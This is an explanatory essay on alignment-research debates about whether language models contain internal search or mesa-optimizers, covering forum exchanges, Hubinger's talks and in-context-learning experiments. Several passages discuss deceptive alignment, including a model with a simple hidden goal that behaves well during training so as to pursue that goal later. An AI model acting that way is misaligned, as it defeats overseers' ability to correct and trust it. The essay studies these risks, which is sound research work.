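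Of the articles the network generated, 31 per cent fitted the first kind of author, 33 per cent fitted the second, and 36 per cent fitted only the kind that believes everything. By the fifth token, a simple linear test on the network's internal state could identify the author's type 98 per cent of the time, which may be close to the best possible accuracy. If the two sets don't overlap, are equally large and use one token per proposition, an author who believes everything will start with five propositions from the same set in 1 article out of 16. Even the best possible guesser would mistake those articles for the work of a one-sided author, so it would be right 97.9 per cent of the time.

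Andreas then set the network's starting state to the average for articles by the first kind of author. The network produced that kind of author's propositions 89 per cent of the time, so the internal state influenced the output.

He found similar evidence in earlier work on a real dataset. Radford and colleagues had trained a network on 82 million Amazon reviews, and one of its neurons tracked whether a review was favourable. The neuron predicted the ratings of film reviews with 92 per cent accuracy, and the researchers could make the network write praise or complaints by fixing the neuron's value.

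These results are evidence that models represent the people they predict, but much weaker evidence that models run optimizers. The encyclopedia's writers only list what they believe and don't plan anything, so a running tally like the one for the weather diaries is enough to tell them apart. As for whether the model has goals of its own, Andreas denied that his network as a whole was an agent, because it doesn't keep to one set of beliefs from one article to the next.

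Andreas's method does suggest how to look for such a goal. Researchers would need to find something in a model's internal state that stays constant across characters with conflicting aims, and show that changing it shifts the model's predictions towards or away from some outcome. In his experiments, Andreas looked only for what distinguishes one author from another.

### 2023: a predictor that manages its own effort

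Hubinger and colleagues agreed with janus that large language models may be best understood as predictors, but thought that a good predictor would contain an optimizer anyway. They listed nine things a language model might be internally, including a loose collection of heuristics, a deceptive agent and a predictive model of the world. They ruled out the loose collection of heuristics for models that can do other cognitive tasks at human level or above, because "predicting agents like humans should require some degree of optimization". This repeats the argument from chess, and they offered no new support for it.

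Hubinger and colleagues also made an argument from limited computation, which doesn't depend on people having goals. To predict what will appear on the Alignment Forum tomorrow, a model can't simulate the whole world in equal detail, so it has to decide which parts to use its computation on. They concluded that this would make any competent predictor a mesa-optimizer "in some capacity". The optimizer's goal would be a better prediction, whereas in the chess example the goal is for White to win. But deciding where to use computation need not involve search. Attention already gives more weight to some parts of the text than to others, and Maxwell had called that optimization only in a trivial sense.

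They were fairly hopeful that such an optimizer would have the right goal. They thought deceptive alignment is most likely when the intended goal is complicated, because a simpler goal can then replace it and still produce good behaviour in training. "Satisfy human preferences" is complicated even for a system that understands the world perfectly, whereas "predict the next token" adds very little to a model of the world, so a simpler goal has less of an advantage over it. They admitted that the argument is complicated by the model's need to represent where its data comes from, which a deceptive model might get around more simply than an honest one.

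Two of the remaining dangers follow from their view that predictors optimize. The first is that a predictor might search through possible programs for one that solves a problem, and run a harmful one. An agent with good goals would try to avoid this, but a pure predictor's objective gives it no reason to. The second comes from further training. A model that predicts humans well must already have the machinery for long-term planning. It would normally use this machinery only to predict planners, but reinforcement learning could lead it to plan for its own goals. If trainers reward a model for acting like a helpful agent, gradient descent may remove the simulation of the agent and keep only the part that optimizes, because that is more efficient.

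This is the missing step between running an optimizer and having a goal. It is plausible, but it depends on training that comes after next-token prediction.

### Predicting someone is harder than being them

Later in 2023, Yudkowsky argued in "GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators" that predicting a piece of text can be far harder than writing it. He was objecting to an assumption behind much of this debate, that a model trained on human text would level off at human ability, which people often made. For example, a web page might list hashes, each followed by the text that produced it. The page's author could easily compute each hash from its text, but a model would have to break the hash function to predict the text from the hash.

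The same applies to ordinary writing. Someone may spend an hour writing a rap battle that the model has to predict as it goes along. A person inventing nonsense words can write whatever they like, but the model has to predict the words they chose. Yudkowsky concluded that GPT's task is harder than being a human, and that it would be surprising if GPTs ended up thinking the way humans do.

If he is right, perfect prediction takes computation more capable than the writer's, not just as capable, as the premise says. But his point also makes it less likely that the model contains a copy of the writer. He compared the predictor to an actress who knows you well enough to reproduce your errors but doesn't make them herself. He thought most of her work would go into figuring out exactly who you are.

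One reply questioned how much a task's difficulty tells us about what a model learns. If you play rock paper scissors and see an encrypted copy of your opponent's move in advance, perfect play requires breaking the encryption, but you can win a third of the time by choosing at random, without learning any cryptography. The reply also asked whether a model's cleverness is what lets it predict people or a result of predicting them. If it forecasts the news better when it writes out a person's reasoning than when it answers directly, some of its ability comes from copying steps that people take.

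Another critic stressed that people and GPTs both have limited resources, so a model will use its capacity where it improves predictions most. Random errors aren't worth trying to predict. The most efficient way to predict systematic errors may often be to imitate the process that produces them. This brings back a version of the original argument, since a model that imitates how a chess player thinks will search when the player does, if it has enough layers.

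A sceptic in the thread thought that a GPT trained only on human chess games would mostly model the psychology of Magnus Carlsen, the former world champion, and would lose to a chess engine. Another commenter answered that this depends on the order of the text. If the records name the winner before the moves, a good enough predictor given the heading "White wins" would have to produce moves that lead to a win for White, and might play better than any human in its training data. The sceptic replied that this would still be pattern matching on human games, and that GPT at the time hadn't even learned to avoid illegal moves.

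## 2022: does compression favour search, or does limited computation favour heuristics?

In August 2022, the main dispute became whether a network has enough layers to search and whether training would lead it to use them that way. Until then, people who expected search had usually relied on the compression argument from 2019, which held that a search procedure plus an objective is a shorter program than a list of everything the procedure would do.

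John Wentworth, an alignment researcher who posts as johnswentworth, held a strong version of this view. While discussing an AI that might learn to care about smiles or presses of a reward button, he wrote that we can probably rule out "a spread of situationally-activated computations", meaning a large collection of habits, each triggered by a particular kind of situation. He thought that encoding all those habits would take far more space than encoding a search process with a few simple objectives.

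*What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It* (johnswentworth, 2022) explained why space matters. If a policy depends on only some of a network's parameters, the others can vary without changing what the network does. More parameter settings then produce that policy, so training is more likely to find one of them.

Suppose a toy network has ten parameters, each either 0 or 1, which gives 1,024 possible settings. A policy that needs particular values for three of them leaves seven free, so 128 settings produce it. A policy that needs particular values for eight leaves two free, so 4 settings produce it. If the two policies perform equally well and training ends at one of these settings at random, it is 32 times as likely to produce the three-parameter policy as the eight-parameter one.

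### A short program can be a slow one

Ivan Vendrov, another contributor to the forum, disagreed in *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search*. He used "search" to mean what Demski calls selection, and he counted a process as more of a search the more candidates it evaluates. He considered gradient descent a clear example of search and a thermostat clearly not one.

His main objection was that description length does not measure running time. Bogosort, which he thought was probably the shortest sorting program, shuffles a list at random until it is in order. Ten cards have 3,628,800 possible orders, so bogosort needs that many shuffles on average. Inserting the cards one by one into their proper places takes at most 45 comparisons but requires a longer program.

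Vendrov thought programmers have misleading intuitions about this. They tend to write the shortest program that solves a problem, because their own time costs more than the computer's, and with unlimited computation the shortest program is usually a search. But the designers of a neural network fix the amount of computation in advance, and gradient descent looks for the parameters that give the best approximate answer within that limit. He imagined a limit of 50 serial steps, with 100 million multiply-adds (a multiplication followed by an addition) in each step and 100 kilobytes of memory for intermediate results. Any computation or memory the network uses for search is unavailable for a better policy.

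The table shows how fast search uses up that total budget of 5 billion multiply-adds, assuming every chess position has 30 legal moves and scoring one position takes 1,000 multiply-adds. It counts only the positions at the end of each line of play.

| Moves ahead | Positions to score | Multiply-adds | Compared with the budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 27,000 | 27 million | 0.5% |
| 4 | 810,000 | 0.81 billion | 16% |
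| 5 | 24.3 million | 24.3 billion | nearly 5 times |
| 6 | 729 million | 729 billion | about 146 times |

A bigger network doesn't help much. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and performs roughly one multiply-add per parameter for each token. That is 35 times Vendrov's budget, but it would allow only one more move of search.

Memory and serial steps limit the search even more. If a position takes up 32 bytes, 100 kilobytes will hold 3,125 positions at a time. Even if the network could score that many in every step, it would score only 156,250 in 50 steps, which is enough to look three moves ahead but not four. If scoring a position takes ten steps in a row, the total falls to 15,625, and the network can look only two moves ahead. Scoring all 15,625 would use about 0.3 per cent of its multiply-adds, leaving the rest for other things, such as recognizing patterns on the board.

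Vendrov thought search was much less likely than people on the forum commonly believed, but he didn't claim to know what gradient descent produces instead. He suggested "a diffuse bundle of heuristics", or something else that people have no good intuitions about.

### Where search might still pay

Vendrov's argument doesn't apply to control, which is how a thermostat works. He accepted that gradient descent could favour control, along with goal-directed behaviour and internal representations of outcomes, and thanked the researcher Richard Ngo for helping him see this. A network could therefore pursue a goal even if Vendrov was right about search.

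He also made an exception for tasks with few regularities, such as solving randomly generated mazes. If no shortcut exists, search takes little or no extra computation, and a preference for simple programs might decide whether the model uses it. Ordinary text is full of regularities, so this exception probably covers only a small part of what a language model has to predict, such as the solution to a puzzle or the text that produced a hash.

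Evolution produced a species that searches, and the 2019 paper had used evolution as its main analogy. Vendrov replied that evolved designs have to fit into a genome, which favours short descriptions, while modern networks have far more parameters than they need. He thought future training methods might have a similar bottleneck, for example if many distant computers had to share updates over slow connections.

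A commenter thought Vendrov overestimated the genome's importance, and that search was central to what humans can do. Vendrov answered that humans succeed because language and imitation let them accumulate and share knowledge, not because individuals are particularly good at thinking or searching. He gave AlphaStar, the StarCraft program, as an example of a very capable system that probably doesn't search.

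The commenter agreed that culture was important but didn't see how that made search unimportant. People can build printing presses and steam engines without first breeding better engineers for generations, and the commenter doubted that a bundle of heuristics could do the same. Vendrov replied that the disagreement was probably about definitions. That reply doesn't really address the steam engine example, because somebody had to invent the engine before anyone else could copy it.

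Vendrov suspected that search is also the more dangerous design at a given level of ability, because it seems more likely to fail badly in new situations. Short programs can be very hard to predict. For example, one simple rule halves a number if it is even, and triples it and adds 1 if it is odd. Repeating this rule from 26 reaches 1 in ten steps, but from 27 it takes 111 steps and climbs as high as 9,232. He concluded that a large, opaque network might be more predictable in practice than a neat program that contains a search, though he wasn't sure how much of the danger comes from search.

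### What Wentworth meant by search

Wentworth replied on 15 August. He had noticed that many people who doubted his ideas were picturing "babble and prune", which means producing whole candidate plans and discarding the bad ones. He didn't think people plan like that. Someone planning a trip to the grocery store knows there are shops everywhere but their calendar is nearly full, so they choose a time first and then a shop near wherever they will be. If they're buying frozen food, they choose a time when they can go straight home.

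Suppose there are 40 possible times, 12 shops and 5 routes. Comparing whole plans means considering 2,400 combinations, but choosing a time, then a shop, then a route means considering only 57 options.

Wentworth therefore defined general-purpose search by its inputs and outputs, regardless of how it works. It takes a problem or goal from a fairly broad range and returns a plan that solves the problem or scores well on the goal.

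Efficient search needs heuristics, and heuristics seem specific to one task, so he had to explain how a search could be both efficient and general. One way to achieve both is to relax the problem by ignoring most of its constraints, then use the solution as a guide to the full problem. If you ignore the walls of a maze, for example, the shortest path to the exit is a straight line. Its length is a rough estimate of the remaining distance, and A*, a standard pathfinding algorithm, uses such estimates to choose which path to explore next.

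On an open grid with the exit 20 squares due east, a search that spreads equally in all directions visits at least 761 squares before it reaches the exit. A* with the straight-line estimate visits 21, including the start and the exit. Walls make the estimate less accurate, but using it often still greatly reduces the number of squares visited.

The other way is to learn heuristics that depend on the environment but barely on the goal. For example, the straight-line estimate works for any start and finish, and a person with a full calendar should settle the time first whether planning a holiday or a cinema visit. A network could learn such a heuristic once and use it for many goals.

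The chess table above overstates the difficulty of search for similar reasons. A program that always examined the best move first could skip most of the tree and look six moves ahead after scoring about 54,000 positions instead of 729 million. But what it can skip depends on the scores of earlier positions, so a network with only 50 serial steps couldn't skip as much.

Wentworth's remaining argument was about recursion. Finding a route from Los Angeles to Seattle involves finding one from Los Angeles to somewhere like Sacramento, so a route-finder can call itself with a new destination. This works only if the destination is an input rather than a fixed part of the program. He called such a search retargetable. One retargetable routine that handles every subproblem takes up less space than a separate routine for each, so he expected training on varied problems to favour it.

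Thane Ruthenis, a commenter, added that the environment favours generality because agents often face new situations, where memorized responses are useless. Machine-learning researchers create the same pressure when they avoid repeating training examples. Wentworth agreed that he had missed this point.

By now, Wentworth and Vendrov were clearly using "search" in two senses. In the thread under Vendrov's post, both accepted A* and gradient descent as central examples. Vendrov counted them because they typically evaluate millions of candidates on realistic problems, while Wentworth counted them because they work on a wide range of problems. Vendrov called a person who considers a few dozen options and otherwise relies on analogies and abstractions "not very search-like", but Wentworth regarded human planning as the most capable kind of search.

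Someone complained that Wentworth's definition seemed to include lookup tables and every other way of solving a problem. Wentworth answered that it excludes methods that work on only a few problems. Vendrov found it strange to call Gauss-Jordan elimination a search, since it solves simultaneous equations without trying any candidates. He eventually offered to say "selection" instead of "search" to avoid confusion. Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, asked Wentworth why he didn't call his version "general-purpose planning".

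A network that compared thousands of rhymes but could do nothing else would perform selection but not general-purpose search. General-purpose search could also occur with hardly any selection, if a network could plan almost anything by breaking it into easy pieces and compared very few candidates. The 2019 definition of a mesa-optimizer is closer to Vendrov's usage, because it requires a system to look through a space of options for ones that score high.

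In the comments under *What's General-Purpose Search*, Vendrov called relaxation a strong argument for expecting something like A* despite the computation it needs, and he added it to the caveats in his own post. He accepted the argument from recursion only for recurrent networks, which can run the same part of themselves repeatedly. Transformers can't do this within a forward pass, so for the language models in this debate he had accepted only Wentworth's argument from relaxation.

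### Short descriptions or small parameters

Vendrov still thought the compression argument was wrong for networks as people trained them then. In his view, they generalize because gradient descent, helped by weight decay, finds functions with a small L2 norm, which is different from having a short description. Weight decay is a penalty that keeps shrinking the parameters, and the L2 norm is the square root of the sum of their squares.

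For example, suppose a network's output is a + b and the right answer is 2. Setting a to 2 and b to 0 uses one parameter, and the squares of a and b add up to 4, whereas setting both to 1 uses two parameters but the squares add up to 2, so weight decay penalises it less.

Vladimir Nesov, his opponent in a long exchange under Vendrov's post, argued that the description is a description of the behaviour and need not play any part in gradient descent. Many settings of the parameters produce roughly the same behaviour. Nesov thought that simpler behaviours, with shorter descriptions, take up more of the space of possible settings. Gradient descent starts at a random point, so it tends to end up in one of these larger regions.

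Vendrov asked what the short description of GPT-3 was, given its 175 billion parameters. Nesov said he had meant relatively short, which "could be 500 gigabytes", and admitted that his wording had been sloppy.

Vendrov's counterexample was a model that consists of a single square matrix of numbers. If the model's behaviour is just what the matrix does, then in general no description of the behaviour is shorter than the matrix. Some simple behaviours, which lose information about the input, each take up more of the space of possible matrices than any one complicated behaviour. But there are so many more complicated behaviours that a random matrix almost certainly has one of them. Nesov had already said that his claim fails when the description has to be exact, so the two mostly agreed on this example. Neither had a reason to think that real networks do or don't resemble it.

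Vendrov also cited distillation, in which engineers train a smaller network to imitate a larger one. He expected that if GPT-3 left most of its parameters free, engineers could shrink it by a factor of 10 to 100, but in practice performance dropped dramatically after a factor of about two. Lucius Bushnaq, who was working on the mathematics of this, replied that a network with half its directions free would already occupy a very large region. He also doubted that free directions always correspond to parameters you can remove. If the output is a × b, for instance, you can double a and halve b without changing the output, but deleting either reduces it to zero.

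Bushnaq thought the two sides might be describing nearly the same thing. By his calculations, a network that computes fewer and smaller independent features has a larger region of parameter settings around its solution. He said this sounded like a measure of complexity, though he wasn't sure it was description length. He guessed that weight decay would push in the same direction by penalizing the passing of information around the network. Vendrov said it would definitely be a crux for him if the two pressures turned out to be roughly equivalent.

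*How likely is deceptive alignment?* (Hubinger, 2022), the transcript of a talk, describes some of the relevant experiments. Mingard and colleagues compared gradient descent with drawing parameters at random until some fit the data, and found that both methods had a fairly similar probability of producing a particular model. This supports Wentworth and Nesov, because it suggests that the size of a region largely determines whether training ends up there.

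Vendrov also cited research on grokking as evidence. In grokking, a network learning arithmetic performs poorly on new problems for a very long time and then converges on an exact algorithm. Vendrov presented this as weight decay slowly replacing memorized answers with a general method.

The premise that training prefers simple solutions of some kind has therefore held up better than Vendrov's post suggests. But neither experiment compares a search with a set of heuristics, and an algorithm for addition is not a search. The compression argument also assumes that the simplest solution to a varied task is a search even when the network has a fixed number of steps, and nobody in these threads offered evidence for that. The mathematician Daniel Murfet later put the open question to Wentworth more precisely, asking whether any general principle of Bayesian statistics implies that general-purpose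 search algorithms should come to dominate the probable explanations of sequential data.

Hubinger added that the result of training may depend on the route it takes. Copies of the language model BERT that had received the same further training sometimes generalized in completely different ways. If that is typical, a compact search may never appear, even if many settings of the model's parameters would implement it, because no series of small improvements leads to it. He leaned slightly towards thinking that the route doesn't matter much, but considered both possibilities plausible.

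### Shah's efficiency objection

Wentworth cared about retargetability partly because he thought it could help align AI. In *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (Wentworth, 2022), he proposed that if an AI contains a retargetable search, researchers could find where its goal is specified and replace it with the one they want. This would remove the danger that the AI has learned the wrong mesa-objective, although people would still have to choose a good goal.

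Rohin Shah thought the systems we care about probably wouldn't contain such a search. He considered the claim that they would unlikely to begin with, because it is very specific about how intelligence works, and he found the arguments for it fairly weak. He also thought that training selects strongly for efficiency, and that search is less efficient than heuristics. A model "can't just consider 10^100 plans" when it has only 10¹⁵ operations. It might well consider ten plans, or even a million, and choose the best, but then most of the work is coming up with those plans.

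Counting in bits makes his point clearer. Picking one plan out of 10¹⁰⁰ takes about 332 bits of information. Choosing the best of a million proposed plans supplies only about 20 of those bits, so whatever proposes the million has to supply the other 312. If the criterion for choosing among them were replaced, the part that proposes plans would still determine most of the system's behaviour.

Wentworth was baffled by this, since Shah obviously knew about A* and other searches that don't check every possibility. Shah said he had meant to include them, and that an A* heuristic is usually specific to its goal, so changing the goal would mean changing the heuristic too. In reply, Wentworth pointed to problem relaxation and to heuristics that serve many goals.

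Shah then realized that he and Wentworth had been imagining different systems. Shah had in mind an AI that is one big search for a single fixed goal. For such a system, he saw no reason why gradient descent wouldn't add shortcuts specific to that goal. Wentworth had in mind an AI that formulates subgoals and hands each one to a search subroutine. Shah hadn't thought of this as a mesa-optimizer, and asked what its mesa-objective would be. Wentworth replied that he wanted to change only the goal of the "outermost call", the search that starts all the others.

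That answer is harder to apply to a pretrained language model. A subroutine that finds good moves for White and then for Black might be fully retargetable, but its goal would depend on the text. If the outermost process only predicts the next token, there may be no outermost search with a goal to replace. The model would then contain general-purpose search but lack the lasting objective that makes a mesa-optimizer dangerous.

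Shah accepted that a trained network could have the structure Wentworth described. He also accepted that his own objection about efficiency didn't clearly apply to it, because he hadn't been thinking about recursion. He still expected real systems to be much more adapted to what they were trained on, with search playing "a more cursory role".

Another commenter defended a view closer to Shah's original position, using the example of Stockfish, a chess program that combines search with highly specialized knowledge of how to win. If you wanted Stockfish to have as many pawns as possible instead, its methods for evaluating positions would be of little use, and you would probably have to recompute its entire table of endgames. The commenter expected specialized shortcuts to multiply a system's speed so much that fully general methods couldn't compete. Others replied that the AIs that matter most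 are the ones that generalize well. Both sides may be right about different cases, but next-token prediction rewards speed on familiar text far more often than it rewards handling a new goal.

### Simplicity and speed in Hubinger's talk

Hubinger used the same two considerations, simplicity and speed, to ask whether training would produce deceptive models. He measured simplicity by how complex an algorithm is to specify in the weights, and speed by how much computation it takes to run. For the analysis, he treated a model as consisting of a world model, an optimization procedure and a mesa-objective, though he didn't think real models would necessarily have that structure.

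All the models he compared need much the same knowledge and the same ability to optimize, so they differ mainly in the length of their objectives. A model that shares its trainers' goal has to encode that goal in full, which may take a lot of space. A deceptive model can have any simple long-term goal, such as collecting gold coins, and work out while it runs that it should behave well in training to get more coins later. A preference for simple models therefore favours the deceptive model if the trainers' goal is complicated, but a preference for fast models counts against it because the extra reasoning takes time.

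Since Hubinger assumed an optimization procedure from the start, the comparison can't show that training would produce one. But his reasons for discounting speed are relevant to Vendrov's argument. He agreed that speed is usually a hard cap set by the size of the model, but pointed out that developers keep raising the cap because a bigger model can use a simpler algorithm that takes more computation and generalizes better.

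His evidence was double descent, a pattern in how a network's errors on new data change with its size. In the translation experiment he showed, errors were highest at about the size where the network was just big enough to fit its training data, and fell again in larger networks. He took this to mean that choosing the smallest model that fits the data, which he equated with favouring speed, gives very poor results. He predicted that training would move further towards simplicity.

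This is good evidence against demanding the smallest possible network, but only indirect evidence about search. The experiment varied the size of the network's internal representation, and increasing that size adds computation to each step without adding steps. A larger network also has more room for heuristics. Hubinger was less worried about deception in pure text prediction because the goal is so simple. He guessed, without much confidence, that pretrained language models after GPT-3 wouldn't be deceptive either.

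### What a search inside a transformer would look like

In November, NicholasKees and janus (2022) asked in *Searching for Search* what kind of search a transformer could run. They found two features of the design that count against the familiar kinds. The first is the lack of recurrence, which makes the number of layers a hard limit on the number of steps, even for an algorithm that is very simple to describe.

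The other is that the layers don't share weights. A program can call the same subroutine repeatedly, but a transformer that uses a subroutine at several stages of one prediction has to learn a separate copy for each. If a routine for evaluating positions takes 10 million parameters and a search uses it at eight successive stages, a transformer would need 80 million parameters for it, while a recurrent network could store it once. NicholasKees and janus concluded that this makes the effective description of such a search very long and probably discourages recursion.

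This is a serious problem for the compression argument, because it removes much of the saving that was supposed to favour search. The argument still has some force, because every position in the text uses the same weights within a layer, so one copy can do a lot of work in parallel. A model that writes out its working also gains a loop that a single forward pass lacks.

So a search inside one forward pass would have to be shallow and parallel, and it might not operate on complete solutions. NicholasKees and janus point out that chess masters remember real positions well because they group pieces into familiar patterns, an advantage that disappears when the pieces are placed at random. A network could similarly search among a few useful concepts instead of a huge number of moves. It could also search among constraints. For example, a chess player who notices a threat can ignore every plan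 that doesn't address it.

NicholasKees and janus also drew on the logit lens, a technique that reads a network's intermediate results as if they came from the last layer. Under this technique, transformers appear to settle on candidate answers early and refine them in later layers. NicholasKees and janus suggested that a transformer might use an early guess to identify constraints, use those constraints to improve the guess, and repeat the process through the layers. They offered this as speculation, and added that transformers might just be using "a giant bag of heuristics".

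A general-purpose search would have to take its target as an input, perhaps from a separate part of the network. Researchers could look for that part and check whether changing it redirects the rest of the computation. But NicholasKees and janus didn't know what form a learned target would take, and a network that divides problems into subproblems might have many targets.

They proposed training transformers on tasks that seem to require search, such as mazes and chess. An early draft of the post explains the choice by comparing tasks. To climb a hill with a single peak, you only need to keep walking upwards. To reverse a cryptographic hash, you have to try one input after another, because a wrong guess doesn't help you choose the next one. A maze is in between. It has plenty of structure, but you often can't tell early on whether a path leads to the exit.

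Even on the right task, researchers could miss a search or wrongly conclude that they had found one. Other researchers had trained simple probes to read chess concepts such as "king safety" from the internal states of AlphaZero. NicholasKees and janus warned that such a probe might instead be detecting something correlated with king safety, such as the number of pieces left on the board, and that the network might not use the information in the way the researchers expect. If a probe finds no candidate moves, the network may still represent them in a form that the probe can't read.

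## Experiments on whether in-context learning is optimization, 2021 to 2026

The 2020 debate left open how GPT-3 learns from a prompt. From 2021, researchers studied this by training small transformers on artificial data, where they knew exactly what there was to learn. Some concluded that a model recognizes which familiar kind of text it is reading, and others that it copies whatever followed similar text earlier in the prompt. A third account, the most relevant to mesa-optimizers, is that the model fits a rule to the examples by gradient descent within a forward pass.

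### Recognizing a familiar kind of text

If a prompt states that Albert Einstein was German and Mahatma Gandhi was Indian, then begins a sentence about Marie Curie, GPT-3's most likely next word is "Polish". *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) traced this ability to training on documents such as encyclopedia biographies, which usually give a name, then a nationality, then an occupation. To predict such documents well, a model has to infer what kind of document it is processing, and it can do the same with a list of examples in a prompt.

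In their theory, each document has a hidden "concept" that governs which words tend to follow which. The model's prediction is an average over the concepts, weighted by how probable each one is given the prompt:

P(answer | prompt) = Σ P(answer | concept, prompt) × P(concept | prompt), summed over all concepts

Suppose there are five equally likely concepts, and each example is three times as probable under the right one as under any other. The probability of the right concept starts at 20 per cent and rises to 43 per cent after one example, 69 after two, 87 after three and 95 after four. This calculation is a running tally like the one in the weather diaries, and it involves no search.

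Real prompts are less natural than this, since a biography wouldn't go straight from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi". Xie and colleagues proved that the predictions still become as accurate as possible with enough examples, provided each example adds more evidence about the concept than the abrupt transitions between examples take away.

They then trained networks on about 10 million tokens of artificial text generated from five concepts. In one test with 64 examples in the prompt, a 12-layer transformer answered 81 per cent of questions correctly and a 16-layer one 85 per cent, although both predicted ordinary text from the dataset equally well. A recurrent network got 96 per cent. Learning from the prompt failed when the training text contained only one concept, or when the prompts came from concepts that weren't in the training text.

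The failure on new concepts fits nostalgebraist's claim that examples only locate a task the model already knows. But training a network on only five kinds of document does little to favor a more general method, so the result may not carry over to GPT-3. *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023), a survey, describes later work in which transformers imitated a Bayesian predictor even on kinds of function absent from their training data.

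*AutoElicit* (2024) cites evidence that large language models violate the martingale property, so they may not be doing exact Bayesian inference either, though they could still be doing something close. The property is much the same as the principle about expected evidence in Krueger's argument against beam search.

### Copying what came next last time

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic studied a mechanism that they could describe step by step (*In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, 2022). An attention layer contains several heads, each of which selects its own information from earlier positions. An induction head continues repeated sequences. For example, after the text "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", it makes the model more likely to predict "sat".

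1. In an earlier layer, another head copies information about the previous token into each position. The position of "sat" now records that it came after "cat".
2. At the second "cat", the induction head looks for a position that came after "cat", and finds "sat".
3. It copies "sat" forward, which makes "sat" more probable as the next word.

If the next word is "sat", the same steps favour "on", and so on through the sentence. This works even for a repeated string of random tokens, so the heads can't be relying on memorized phrases.

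Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. In the 34 transformers they studied, most in-context learning appeared during a short period early in training, when induction heads formed. When they changed the design so that the heads formed at a different time, in-context learning appeared at that time too. Removing the heads from small models greatly reduced in-context learning. The evidence for large models was mainly correlational, and they suggested more tentatively that most in-context learning there comes from similar heads that match similar rather than identical tokens.

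In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) studied how training produces an induction head in a simplified transformer. They proved that training stays within a 19-dimensional subspace of the parameter space, and found that only 3 of those dimensions account for the head's formation. The time the head takes to form grows with the square of the context length.

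An induction head looks for a match in the text, but it doesn't produce possible answers and rank them by an objective. Olsson and colleagues mentioned mesa-optimization only as something in-context learning might make possible in future, "whether or not it does so today".

### One attention layer as one step of gradient descent

Copying can't produce an answer that isn't in the prompt. If a prompt pairs 1 with 2 and 2 with 4, then ends with 3, copying the answer from the nearest example gives 4. To get 6, the network has to work out the rule.

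*What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (Garg, Tsipras and colleagues, 2022) trained transformers on problems with a new linear rule in every prompt, and compared the results with standard methods such as least squares, which finds the rule with the smallest total squared error. *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?* (Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues, 2022) showed that a chain of transformer layers could carry out a step of gradient descent on such a problem, and that trained transformers performed about as well as models fitted by gradient descent. But similar performance doesn't show that training had produced the weights described in the paper.

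In *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (2022), von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues found a much simpler construction that needs only one attention layer. It uses linear attention, which keeps the raw relevance scores, whereas ordinary attention uses the softmax function to turn them into positive weights that add up to 1.

Suppose the hidden rule is y = wx and the prompt contains N examples. The least-squares loss is

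L(w) = (1/2N) Σ (w xᵢ − yᵢ)²

One step of gradient descent with learning rate η changes w by

Δw = −(η/N) Σ (w xᵢ − yᵢ) xᵢ

If w starts at 0, the prediction for a new input x after one step is therefore

Δw x = (η/N) Σ yᵢ (xᵢ x)

Linear attention can compute the right-hand side without computing w explicitly. The layer multiplies the new input, x, by each example's input, xᵢ, to get a score. It then multiplies each score by that example's output, yᵢ, and adds up the results. The fixed factor η/N can be part of the layer's weights.

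Suppose the examples are (1, 2) and (2, 4), the new input is 3 and the learning rate is 0.2. Gradient descent gives Δw = 0.1 × (2 × 1 + 4 × 2) = 1, so it predicts 3. Attention scores the two examples 3 and 6, adds 3 × 2 and 6 × 4 to get 30, multiplies by 0.1, and also predicts 3.

The layer also subtracts the new rule's prediction from each example's output, which leaves the examples (1, 1) and (2, 2). An identical second layer can use these updated examples to take another step.

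| Layers | Implied value of w | Prediction for 3 | Loss on the examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 1.25 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 0.313 |
| 3 | 1.75 | 5.25 | 0.078 |

A learning rate of 0.4 would have reached 6 in one step here. Training can adjust the rate, but the same weights are used for every prompt, and the best rate varies between prompts.

### What training found

The construction proves that a linear attention layer can take a step of gradient descent. To test whether a trained layer does this, von Oswald and colleagues trained a single linear attention layer on an endless supply of new problems, each with ten examples whose inputs were lists of ten numbers.

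The trained layer made almost the same predictions as one step of gradient descent with the best fixed learning rate, and it responded in the same way to inputs larger than any in training. Its weights also matched the construction once the researchers corrected for an arbitrary difference in scale. Averaging the trained weights with the constructed ones produced a layer that performed just as well. The match in weights is much stronger evidence than a match in performance, because very different algorithms can give the same answers.

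The title of *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (2023) suggests why the match is so close. If one such layer can do no better than one step, successful training must produce that step or something equivalent.

Von Oswald and colleagues also tried repeating a fixed set of training problems. The layer didn't match gradient descent with only 128 problems, but matched it almost perfectly with more than about 2,000. The experiment supports, at least for linear rules, Demski's suggestion that enough variety makes a general method of adapting easier to learn than separate responses. It may help explain why Xie and colleagues' transformers, trained on only five concepts, failed on new ones.

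The match with gradient descent was less exact in more realistic networks. Transformers with several linear layers outperformed the same number of steps of plain gradient descent. To match them, von Oswald and colleagues needed a variant they called GD++, which also transforms the inputs at each layer so that later steps make faster progress. A single softmax head couldn't match gradient descent at all. In the example above, softmax would turn the scores of 3 and 6 into weights of about 0.05 and 0.95, and so return an average of roughly 3.9 instead of a sum. Two heads partly cancelled each other's errors and came much closer, but the match was still imperfect.

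They acknowledged that their findings probably explained only a limited part of in-context learning, and that transformers might learn in other ways too.

### Blaine's objections

Blaine, who runs an AI safety group in Tokyo, had hoped the paper would provide "an accidental mesa-optimizer in the wild". In *No convincing evidence for gradient descent in activation space* (2023), Blaine explained why the paper did not provide one.

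One objection is that the regression problems differ greatly from most uses of GPT. If a user gives GPT the capitals of France, England and Spain and then asks for Germany's, GPT has already learned the answer in training and only has to identify the task, much as nostalgebraist had argued. In the regression problems, the task is always the same, and the model has to learn the rule from the prompt. Von Oswald's group had also trained its model specifically to learn from examples, which OpenAI hadn't done with GPT-3.

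Blaine also distrusted the linear attention, having once failed to get linear transformers to work for a self-driving car company. For a linear model, a step of gradient descent is a fairly simple calculation, so it isn't very surprising that a linear attention layer can perform it. With softmax attention, the trained network and gradient descent no longer responded identically to changes in the input. Blaine took this to mean they weren't running the same algorithm.

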